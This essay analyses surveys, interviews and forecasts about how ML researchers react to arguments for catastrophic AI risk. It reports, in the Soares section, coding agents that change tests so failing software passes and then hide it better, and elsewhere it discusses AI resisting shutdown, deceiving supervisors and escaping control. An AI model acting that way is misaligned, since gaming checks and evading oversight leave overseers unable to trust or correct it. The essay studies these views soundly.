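Another common reply was that humans have alignment problems too. People disagree and cheat each other, yet civilisation carries on, so perhaps misaligned AI would be no worse. Gates answered that most individual humans have far less power than a very advanced AI might have, and that humans resemble one another in biology and culture, whereas an AI system's values could be much stranger. Gates added that people have the chance to align AI systems because they build them, which is a reason to work on the problem but does little to show that it is dangerous. The point about power seems the strongest. A selfish person usually needs other people's cooperation, which limits the damage they can do, and it is unclear whether a selfish machine would need it.

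Readers raised two main objections to the second claim, about shutdown. One was that designers would not choose a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) that gave a system an incentive to avoid being shut down. Taken literally, this misses the argument, which is that almost any goal would create the incentive without anyone putting it there. But the objection may mean that a trained network doesn't have goals or make plans to protect them, and that would be a real disagreement. The other objection was that humans or other AI systems would supervise. Gates wanted good oversight but worried that a system that reasons better than its supervisor could deceive it. A few researchers suggested not telling the AI that anyone could switch it off, but Gates thought a system capable enough to be dangerous would work that out by itself.

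Of the interviewees, 22% thought humanity would never build the advanced AI that the argument is about, most often because they didn't see current progress leading to it. Others thought that human biology or creativity was special, or that an AI would need a body. Seventeen were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and Gates thought the war had influenced some of these answers.

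Similar views appear when Field asks for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. Of the ten answers Field prints, one says the pressing danger is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", another points to slow damage to society from fake news and inequality, and two doubt that current methods can lead to general AI. Three others lean toward taking catastrophic risk seriously, including one that names as the misconception the belief that people can turn off an AI that behaves badly.

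The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Field used the language model Claude to extract the main questionnaire's nine statements from 42 of Gates's transcripts. Those statements therefore restate the objections Gates heard, in neater wording. The open answers, at least, are in the respondents' own words. The interview counts are also less reliable because one person did most of the sorting of answers into categories and Gates corrected only some of it. The category about ordinary progress contained an especially mixed set of answers.

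### Standing, style and premises

Readers may object to the author's standing to advise them, the style of the text, or a premise of the argument. Anyone planning outreach needs to tell these apart because each calls for a different response. A different author may resolve the first kind of objection and a rewrite the second, but an objection to a premise calls for evidence, a better argument, or a concession.

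| Objection | Who raised it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| I want to hear from AI researchers | Pilot readers | Standing |
| Too much emphasis on fear | Pilot readers, interviewees | Style |
| Dramatic storytelling | A reader in Field's study | Style |
| Too philosophical | Pilot readers | Style or premise |
| Speculative, lacks evidence | Pilot readers, a reader in Field's study | Style or premise |
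| The trend may not continue | Two readers in Field's study | Premise |
| Testing or oversight will catch problems | Interviewees | Premise |
| Designers will choose better objectives | Interviewees | Premise |
| Humans are misaligned too | Interviewees | Premise |
| Advanced AI will never exist | Interviewees | Premise |

The pilot's readers mostly complained about standing and style, while the interviewees mostly complained about premises. This must be partly because the readers had to comment on an essay, while the interviewees were asked, "What do you think of the argument?" The interviewees minded the style too. Many were frustrated with public talk about AI, and Gates heard a good deal about the Terminator films.

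The two complaints in the middle of the table are the hardest to classify as objections to the writing or to the claims. A reader who calls a text "philosophical" might mean that its paragraphs are long and abstract, or that nobody can learn about real systems by imagining far more capable ones. A researcher who objects to what Steinhardt calls the philosophy approach is rejecting a method of reasoning, so shorter paragraphs presumably wouldn't resolve the objection.

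### If it was the writing

One interpretation of the scorn is that researchers would accept much more of the argument if the right people presented it in the right way. The best support for this comes from *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, where Hobbhahn reports that academics were less likely to take the problem seriously when the conversation began with existential risk. They were more interested when it began with a technical problem, such as how to control a system or understand what happens inside it. Many of these conversations still reached existential risk, usually after about half an hour.

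Hobbhahn also found that explaining in detail how deep learning could go wrong usually worked well, and named Cotra's writing as a model. Yet Cotra's essay came seventh of eight in the pilot. If much the same argument can succeed in conversation and do badly on the page, then delivery probably matters. But conversation has other advantages, since the listener can interrupt with an objection and get an answer, and may be kinder to a person than to a web page. Hobbhahn also kept no scores. The few professors among the listeners tended to be more dismissive. Hobbhahn guessed that they had more of their status invested in their present work, saw Hobbhahn as junior, and had lived through earlier waves of excitement about AI that came to nothing, none of which concerns writing style.

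Some objections may also come from misunderstanding. Hobbhahn met academics who thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the alignment literature than from disagreeing with it. Experts who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Even this may exaggerate the effect of knowledge, because the sample included AI safety researchers, who know the term and chose their jobs partly because they were worried about the risks.

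The interviews give little support to the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. Of the 55 researchers who at some point called the alignment argument valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of it were only somewhat more likely to accept the argument. Field's other main finding was that experts' beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Field took this as a sign of deeper differences over what AI is. Such differences also count against the ignorance explanation, because they are probably harder to address in a paragraph than a missing definition.

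### If it was the claims

The opposing interpretation is that researchers reject the claims about existential risk, and that the popular texts are popular because they leave those claims out. One commenter on the pilot drew this conclusion from the list of criticisms, reasoning that if readers dislike a focus on existential risk, they like arguments for AI safety that don't cover its main concern. The low ratings for Cotra and Carlsmith, whose texts are the most direct about that risk, fit this interpretation well.

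The interviews kept the presentation roughly constant, because Gates put both claims to most of the same people, in the same conversation and manner. In the talk, which covers the first 86 interviews, Gates reports that researchers were much less willing to agree with the shutdown claim than with the claim that systems will miss what their designers intended, partly because the shutdown claim implied that things could be very dangerous. Standing and style can't explain this difference, because Gates made both claims a few minutes apart. But the shutdown question always came second and some interviews never reached it, which limits the comparison. According to the later analysis of all 97 interviews, researchers were fairly evenly split on both claims, so the gap may have been smaller than Gates first thought.

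Hobbhahn thought that whether academics took safety seriously depended strongly on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon, but cautioned that the sample was too small to generalise from. A researcher who expects advanced AI in 200 years can follow every step of Carlsmith's argument and still think the risk is somebody else's problem. Gates had some sympathy with this view, noting that people who worried about AI in the 1950s could have done little useful work on alignment because they didn't know about deep learning.

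But Gates's own talk does not fit easily with the simple version of this reading. Its first 23 minutes make the case for existential risk without obviously softening the conclusion. Gates argues that an AI system at or above human level could earn money, copy itself and improve its own code, that it might come to treat humans as obstacles, and that people may get only one chance to align it. Gates also argues that such a system could probably find ways to kill people if it had an incentive to. All of this was on the pilot's reading list, and the readers still ranked the talk second. So researchers did not automatically mark a text down for mentioning extinction.

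The tone may have helped. Gates tells the audience to evaluate the argument for themselves and compares the danger to people stepping on ants without malice. Gates then spends most of the remaining minutes on other researchers' objections and partly accepts some of them. But readers may have enjoyed those later minutes enough to overlook what they disliked in the earlier ones. The result, from one talk and about 28 readers, is evidence against the idea that researchers like only texts that avoid the subject of extinction, but it can't show that they would accept Carlsmith's conclusion if someone presented it better.

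It is probably the case that presentation affects whether researchers give the argument a hearing, and that their opinion of it afterwards depends on the premises. If so, better-chosen authors and formats would help up to a point, but would not persuade researchers who trust testing.

### What a study with swapped names would show

One commenter proposed swapping the authors' names, which would test whether even the criticisms that sound like complaints about content depend on readers' respect for the author. Half the readers, chosen at random, would get Cotra's essay under Cotra's name, and the other half would get it under the name of a well-known ML researcher. The effect of the name is the average rating under the well-known name minus the average under Cotra's. Because the text is identical, neither the style nor the premises could cause the difference.

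It would be useful to analyze liking and agreement separately. If the famous name raised liking but not agreement, that would suggest that an author's reputation makes readers friendlier without making the premises more believable. If both rose a good deal, many of the complaints about speculation would seem to come from readers not knowing the author. If neither changed, reputation would not explain the reactions to that essay. The experiment still wouldn't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the premises. To do that, another group could read the essay with its real byline but without the ending, so that it stopped before humans lose control.

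Such a study needs more readers than the pilot had. Individual ratings in the pilot had a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true half-point difference between two separate groups, at the usual significance threshold, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.1 / 0.5)² ≈ 76

people, or roughly 150 in all. With 28 readers split into two groups of 14, the name would have to move the average by nearly 1.2 points before the study had the same chance of noticing.

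False bylines also deceive the participants, whom the researchers hope to win over. An experimenter could partly avoid this by using an essay that an ML professor and a philosopher really wrote together. The experimenter could truthfully tell some readers that it was by the professor and a co-author, and others that it was by the philosopher and a co-author. No known study has used either method, so nobody can say how much of the pilot's ranking comes from the bylines.

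### Choosing arguments by how readers receive them

Even if a study found the most persuasive author, tone and format, some people who share the concerns about AI behind the pilot would be uneasy about using the result. The commenter who feared that persuasive methods work equally well for false conclusions was "pretty scared" by the suggestion of starting with gentle texts. This commenter thought that supporters of an argument should throw it out if its strength didn't depend on whether it was true.

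An example with invented numbers shows what the commenter was afraid of. Suppose a plain essay convinces 40% of readers if its conclusion is true and 10% if it is false. Being convinced is then good evidence for the conclusion, because it is four times as likely when the conclusion is true. Suppose a polished version convinces 80% of readers if the conclusion is true and 60% if it is false. It persuades more readers in both cases, but being convinced is now weaker evidence, because it is only about 1.3 times (80 / 60) as likely when the conclusion is true.

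Other improvements, such as defining a term or cutting a repetitive page, may help readers accept a sound argument but not an unsound one, and may make errors easier to spot. Improvements that help readers judge an argument and those that merely win them over both raise the pilot's ratings for liking and agreement, so the ratings can't be used to tell them apart.

The person who made the suggestion replied that they had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that they would be happy for someone who thinks AI is not an existential risk to use the same method on them, starting with the points they found most sensible and giving them time to think. That is a good test of fairness, because manipulators rarely want their own methods used on them. They agreed that an earlier mention of propaganda had given the wrong impression, and removed it. Another commenter thought it fine to adjust tone,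 topic, timing and length as long as nobody misled anyone. A further suggestion, to frame alignment so that it "just seems natural", was less reassuring because it is close to what the worried commenter had in mind.

Hobbhahn met the same problem in person. One commenter asked whether a poster that mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans wasn't itself alarmist, and another warned that misunderstandings about AI safety will persist if people avoid existential risk when they present the field. Hobbhahn answered that existential risk should come up, but not first, and that it matters whether the speaker admits that experts are very uncertain or announces that everyone is going to die. Admitting uncertainty is persuasive, and it is also honest if the speaker is in fact uncertain. Hobbhahn advised explaining rather than convincing, and not making listeners feel pressured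 if the explanation was poor. Hobbhahn also learned from this approach, because academics pointed out skipped steps and research Hobbhahn hadn't known about.

A commenter made the more basic criticism that the pilot rested on a "risky presupposition" that the texts were right and only the framing needed work. The commenter thought that effective altruists, given how much they were spending on AI safety, should find out why knowledgeable ML researchers had other priorities. It also seemed suspicious to the commenter that those researchers got so little intellectual credit.

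Gates's reply was partly good. Gates pointed to the section of the talk about the interviews, which had asked about 100 researchers for those reasons, and promised more data, which later appeared. But Gates also wrote that the disagreement was not suspicious, because effective altruists and AI researchers have different goals, and a selfish person might rationally work on AI even if the risk were high. That might explain why people who believe in the risk carry on as before, but not why researchers would doubt it. The interviewees who doubted it mostly talked about testing, objectives and oversight.

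The charge is a fair criticism of the pilot as outreach. When researchers gave low ratings to texts the pilot's designers admired, the designers concluded that researchers needed different materials. They may well be right, but low ratings from qualified readers could also mean that a text has a weak step in its argument, and the write-up doesn't explore that possibility. One commenter suggested keeping a panel of ML researchers whose work would include checking the arguments sceptically for flaws in logic. Such a panel could ask each reader to name the first premise they reject and say what evidence would change their mind, which would be useful whether or not the argument is right.

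## Does a short reading change how worried researchers say they are?

Nobody has established whether a few minutes' reading changes how worried ML researchers say they are about AI. In the only randomised experiment on the question, Field found no significant difference in concern between experts who read a warning and experts who read an ordinary news article about AI. But only about 22 experts read each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a change large enough to matter. Kestin and Soares found that concern rose after a public event at Harvard, but they studied members of the public who had listened for an hour, and they had no comparison group.

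### Four passages and nine statements

About two-thirds of the 111 experts in Field's survey were academics, and most of the others were industry engineers or AI safety researchers. The experts first rated how well they knew various technical terms, and then how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each expert then read one of four passages, which the survey software chose at random, and rated the same nine statements again.

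Two of the passages, Russell's excerpt and Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario in *Situational Awareness*, are warnings about AI in particular. Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is also a warning, but mostly about other technologies. The control passage, a WIRED article by Will Knight about a way to block malicious uses of AI, mentions neither artificial general intelligence (AGI) nor existential risk.

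These were the experts' views before they read anything:

| Statement | Share agreeing | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, with welfare that matters | 57% | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
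| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Every average in the last column is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so the column probably covers only seven safety researchers.

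At least 20% of the experts must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second. The two views are compatible because "overstated" compares the risk with what other people claim about it. But this makes the first statement an awkward measure of worry. Someone who found Aschenbrenner's scenario exaggerated could finish it more worried about AI and also more convinced that people overstate the risks.

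Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most "plausible and convincing". After reading, the experts agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. However, Field found no significant effect from any passage, and even Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario and the WIRED article drew similar responses. So even the highest-rated passage did not detectably change its readers' views, which the pilot's ratings could not have shown.

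The design may have kept any differences small. The whole survey took about 15 minutes, so people could remember their earlier answers, and some probably repeated them to be consistent. The statement about researchers' concern already averaged 3.92 out of 5, which left little room for a rise. The WIRED article wasn't entirely neutral, and may have reminded some readers that people misuse AI or reassured others that somebody had found a remedy.

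### How large a change could the experiment have missed?

The sample size matters more than any of these details. Of the 111 experts, 87 finished the reading and reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. The experiment's chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power) depends on that number and on how much experts differ from one another.

On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points. The average of 22 answers therefore has a standard error of 1.19 / √22 = 0.25. The standard error of the difference between two passages is

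√(0.254² + 0.254²) = 0.36.

At the usual threshold, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.70 points. A true difference of exactly 0.70 would reach the threshold only half the time, since the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of success, the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect is therefore

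(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.36 = 1.0 point.

This calculation uses only the answers people gave after reading. Subtracting each person's earlier answer can help, for the same reason as a paired test of the pilot's ratings. The standard deviation of the change is

1.19 × √(2 × (1 − r)),

where r is the correlation between the answers before and after. If r is 0.5, the result is 1.19 again and the subtraction gains nothing. If r is 0.8, which is plausible for answers given a few minutes apart, it falls to 0.75, and the smallest reliably detectable difference falls to about 0.6 points.

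| True difference between two passages | Chance of detecting it with 22 readers each | The same, using earlier answers (r = 0.8) | Readers per passage for an 80% chance | The same, using earlier answers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 9% | 14% | 555 | 222 |
| 0.5 points | 29% | 60% | 89 | 36 |
| 1.0 point | 80% | 99% | 22 | 9 |

A full point would be a very large effect for five minutes' reading. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on this statement, so a one-point shift would move the average academic more than half the way to the average safety researcher's view. Even a 0.6-point shift would close more than a third of the gap. The experiment is fairly good evidence that no passage had an effect that large, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

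A null result is almost no evidence against a difference of 0.2 points. An experiment like this would find nothing significant 86% to 91% of the time if the passage truly had an effect of that size, and 95% of the time if it had no effect.

Field takes the similar responses to contrasting passages as support for the view that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. That may be true, but with 22 readers per passage, the experiment would usually have produced the same null result even if the readers were open-minded and each moved by a fifth of a point.

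Detecting a difference of 0.2 points with four passages would take about 890 people who finish the survey, assuming r is 0.8. At the completion rate from Field's 1,090 e-mails, that means inviting roughly 11,000 researchers. This is a lot for one person on a summer fellowship, but AI Impacts has written to about 20,000 researchers for a single survey. Using only Russell's excerpt and the WIRED article would have given each passage about 43 readers and lowered the smallest reliably detectable difference from 0.6 points to about 0.45.

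### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

If unfamiliarity with the alignment literature causes scepticism, as Field suggests, the right reading should make researchers more concerned. The main evidence that it does is a correlation of −0.23, among 111 people, between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and calling catastrophic risks overstated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the true relationship could be moderate or close to zero.

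The few safety researchers in the sample, most of them from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge during which Field ran the study, could have produced most of the correlation by themselves. Suppose that familiarity and scepticism are unrelated among the safety researchers and also among everyone else. The correlation across the whole sample would still be

−p × (1 − p) × a × b,

where p is the share of safety researchers, a is how much more familiar with the term they are than everyone else, and b is how much less they agree that the risks are overstated. Both gaps are in standard deviations of the whole sample. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and b is about 1.4. The value of a is a guess, but 2 seems reasonable for specialists in a sample where 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The formula then gives

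−0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.4 = −0.23.

The exact match is luck, and a smaller value of a would leave some of the correlation unexplained. But a correlation of this size can arise without any link between familiarity and concern among ordinary ML researchers. Calculating the correlation for the academics alone would be a simple check.

Even if the link held among academics, the causation could run either way. Someone already worried about AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary. A third factor might also cause both, such as having colleagues who work on safety and talk about it.

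The other comparisons have similar problems. "Scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Only 15% of experts who knew the term well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of the sample knew the term that well, so the 15% represents three or four people.

More experts also knew the vocabulary than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, plus anyone in the 63% who knew only the name.

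About half the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them must have accepted something like this conclusion without knowing the term well, so a reading that taught them the term would give them a label for a view they already held.

The reading experiment does very little to support the theory or to count against it. It did not show that reading reduces scepticism, but it would probably have missed the effect even if Field were right. Random assignment avoids the question of whether familiarity or lower scepticism came first, so the experiment should have been a better test than the correlation. If the whole correlation were causal, raising familiarity by one standard deviation would lower agreement that risks are overstated by 0.23 × 1.19 = 0.27 points. If a five-minute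 passage raised readers' familiarity by a full standard deviation, which is a generous assumption, the experiment would have detected the resulting drop in agreement little more than one time in five, even with r at 0.8.

Results from a much larger sample suggest that researchers unfamiliar with AI risk may not dismiss it. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about this little or very little, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That is a high probability for such an outcome, and it matched the median for all respondents.

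Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. Learning more may make researchers more worried, or worried researchers may spend more time on the subject, and the result fits either explanation equally well. Some respondents may also have thought hard about social impacts such as jobs or misinformation without reading the alignment literature or encountering Russell's argument.

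### An hour with Nate Soares at Harvard

The event that Kestin and Soares studied took place on 11 March 2026. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised it with the full title of the book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, so attendees could know the book's conclusion before they came. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

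Soares's argument, as reported in The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), differs from Russell's in where the wrong goal comes from. Russell worries that people will write down an objective that leaves something out. Soares argued that developers train AI systems instead of designing their inner workings, and that training gives the systems drives that only roughly match what the developers wanted. He compared this to evolution, which gave humans a desire for sex that used to lead reliably to reproduction. People now use birth control to satisfy the desire without reproducing.

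Soares also had an everyday example that Gates's 2022 talk lacked. A coding agent that has to make failing software pass its tests will sometimes change the tests instead. When a user objects, Soares said, the agent apologises and sometimes does it again while hiding it better. He then argued that a sufficiently capable system could improve its own code and escape human control, and that people should stop developing superintelligence but keep self-driving cars, chatbots and medical AI.

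Kestin presented him with counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. This made the event more balanced than a lecture, but it also makes any change in the audience's views harder to attribute to one argument.

Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Using the midpoint of each range, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, the smallest increase possible with these seven ranges. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

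That lopsided split is very unlikely to be chance. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This means the observed moves are 3,734 times as probable if each of the 35 had a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, the rate actually observed, as they are if up and down were equally likely. But the ratio doesn't show why people moved up. The cause may have been the arguments, an hour's thought about extinction or a demand effect.

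The study had no control group, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Soares and Kestin, who were on stage between the two surveys, also co-authored the study. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please them but doesn't remove it.

The lack of a control group also helps explain why a study of 89 people could find a clear change when Field, with 87, found none. Comparing everyone with their own earlier answers can detect much smaller changes than comparing one group of 22 with another. If Field had pooled all 87 readers this way, the smallest reliably detectable change would have been about 0.23 points, again assuming r is 0.8. But the pooled result would have included the readers of the WIRED article, so it could not have shown that the warnings caused any change.

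### Newcomers and self-described experts

People who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one attendee who had heard nothing at all about it.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
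| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their estimates more because the arguments were new to them. Someone who has already read Soares's book has little reason to change their estimate after hearing him summarise it. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole audience, which suggests that some of their first answers were close to guesses.

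However, some of the pattern may arise because Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event. An attendee whose estimate had just jumped might well conclude that they had known less than they thought, and tick "a little". That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. Asking at the start would have avoided the problem.

The result for the experts is very uncertain. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about language models learning from human data. But only two of the ten experts moved, both down, and if each had been equally likely to move up or down, both would have moved down one time in four. The absence of upward moves isn't conclusive either. Even if experts were as likely to move up as the people with a great deal of exposure, 22% of whom did, there would be no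 upward moves among ten experts about 8% of the time.

These experts were people at a public lecture who described their own exposure to arguments about AI risk as expert level, which a philosopher or a keen reader of blogs could also have done. The survey asked about their occupations only in broad categories, such as "faculty or academic researcher", and did not ask whether they worked on AI, so none of them is known to have been an ML researcher.

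The Harvard answers also complicate Field's theory about familiarity. If learning the arguments makes people more worried and the effect lasts, attendees who already knew a lot should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between earlier exposure and the estimates people arrived with, and after the event, those with less exposure gave higher estimates. Perhaps the effect of a talk fades, or perhaps people who choose to attend a lecture with this title are worried whether or not they have read much. There was no later survey of the same people to check whether the effect fades.

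A similar effect on a typical ML researcher would be hard to detect. The Harvard audience began with a median estimate of 50%. Researchers gave AI Impacts an estimate of 5% on a similar question, though that question did not assume that companies proceed unimpeded. The Harvard average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.3. The same change in odds would move a researcher from 5% to about 6.4%. This is a rough translation because it treats an average as one person's opinion, but a researcher who made that change would very likely give the same answer as before on Field's five-point scale.

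## Do longer reading and discussion change more minds?

About half the ML researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 said months later that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Forecasters who spent up to 100 hours on AI risk barely changed their estimates of it. These results don't show that a short conversation works better than long study, because most of the forecasters were not ML researchers, many had already made up their minds, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs can be too small to change a forecast.

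### What interviewees said months later

Gates's 97 paid interviews are the main evidence on how discussion, as opposed to reading, affects ML researchers, because the interviewees could argue back. Five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 of the interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes.

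These are self-reports without a comparison group, so nobody knows how many researchers would say the same after a paid conversation about another subject, or after six months of AI news and no conversation. The answers also don't include the direction or size of the change, so a researcher who became more worried and one who became more certain that the worry is misplaced could both report a lasting effect.

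Attrition, at least, is not much of a problem, because 95% of the interviewees replied when Gates contacted them again. If the 51% refers only to those who replied, and everyone else felt no effect, the share of all interviewees would still be about 48%.

The 41% figure is less reliable because Gates added the question partway through the project and tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the 39 interviewees who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share would be 24 out of 97, or 25%. The true figure is probably between the two.

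The transcripts contain some evidence that doesn't depend on interviewees' memories. Thirty people said at some point that humanity would never build advanced AI, and nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might arrive. In the four cases Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests these people had revised their view. The revisions were mostly modest. Four of the nine expected advanced AI in more than 200 years, three in 50 to 200, and two within 50. It seemed to Gates that people who had never thought about the question were the most likely to revise their answer, much like the newcomers at the Harvard event.

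About 14 people (15%) did something new at work. This is more than Hobbhahn's experience suggests, though a "new action" could be as small as reading a paper. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all 13 wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or some incentive.

That is 24%, close to the 29% (8 of 28) who seemed interested to Gates after the pilot's five-hour survey. The comparison is rough because Gates asked interviewees directly, and tended to skip those who had rejected the arguments, but judged the pilot's readers by impression. With only 28 readers, the pilot's true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 49%. Still, these results give no sign that an afternoon of reading persuaded more researchers than a conversation did.

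### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Superforecasters have produced the most detailed record of what people accept and reject in an argument about AI risk. In 2022 and 2023 they reviewed the full report behind Carlsmith's talk, the lowest-rated item in the pilot. Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, ran the project, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for it.

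Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and each assumes that the ones before it are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
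4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The superforecasters' figures below are the group's medians from May 2023.

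| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, all premises so far | Superforecasters, all premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

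The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that people will be able to build such systems, will have strong reasons to, and will find safe ones much harder to make. That is twice Carlsmith's probability for the same three premises combined. They gave the fourth premise a lower probability than Carlsmith did, so their combined probability was no longer higher. The larger disagreement was over the fifth, where Carlsmith's probability was eight times theirs. They also gave a much lower probability for the sixth, but Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a good forecasting record is less relevant.

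A single rating of agreement, like the pilot's, would hide all this. It would count these readers as rejecting the argument, even though they accepted more readily than its author did that alignment is hard. More evidence that objectives go wrong would not help persuade them, because they seem to have doubted that the damage would become so large, or that people would be unable to stop it.

### Why 0.2% and 1% are both the group's answer

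When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of the whole sequence, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their answers on the six premises. This is possibly because people find it hard to assume the earlier premises while judging a later one. Anyone who imagines AI systems already doing a trillion dollars of damage should probably think it more likely that people could lose control. A forecaster who doesn't adjust for this will give too low a figure at each step, and the errors multiply. Some critics of long arguments in this form call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

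Multiplying medians is also unreliable in itself, because the result can differ from the median of each person's own product. Suppose three people give two premises probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. Here the product of the medians is too high, and with other numbers it could be too low.

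Views changed in both directions in Good Judgment's project. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters each reviewed the report alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another. Other superforecasters joined before a final round in May 2023.

| | Working alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% |
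| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Direct answer | 0.3% | 1% |

The group's direct estimate of the risk more than tripled, but the estimate implied by its answers on the premises fell by about three-quarters, so it is unclear whether discussion made these readers more or less worried. Some of the change may also have come from the new members, or from the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds. Nobody recorded the superforecasters' estimates before they read Carlsmith's report, so the project can't show what effect the reading itself had.

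### The reviewers labelled AI experts

Good Judgment labeled ten of the original 21 reviewers "AI experts", but the label doesn't show whether they did ML research, so these ten can't substitute for the conference authors in the pilot. Before the discussion, their median answers differed most from the other eleven reviewers' on the sixth premise, that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe (20% vs. 95%). Their median was higher for alignment being difficult (65% vs. 40%) but lower for high-impact failures (13.5% vs. 40%). For the whole sequence, their median was about 0.15%, compared with about 0.35% among the eight other reviewers who gave a usable number.

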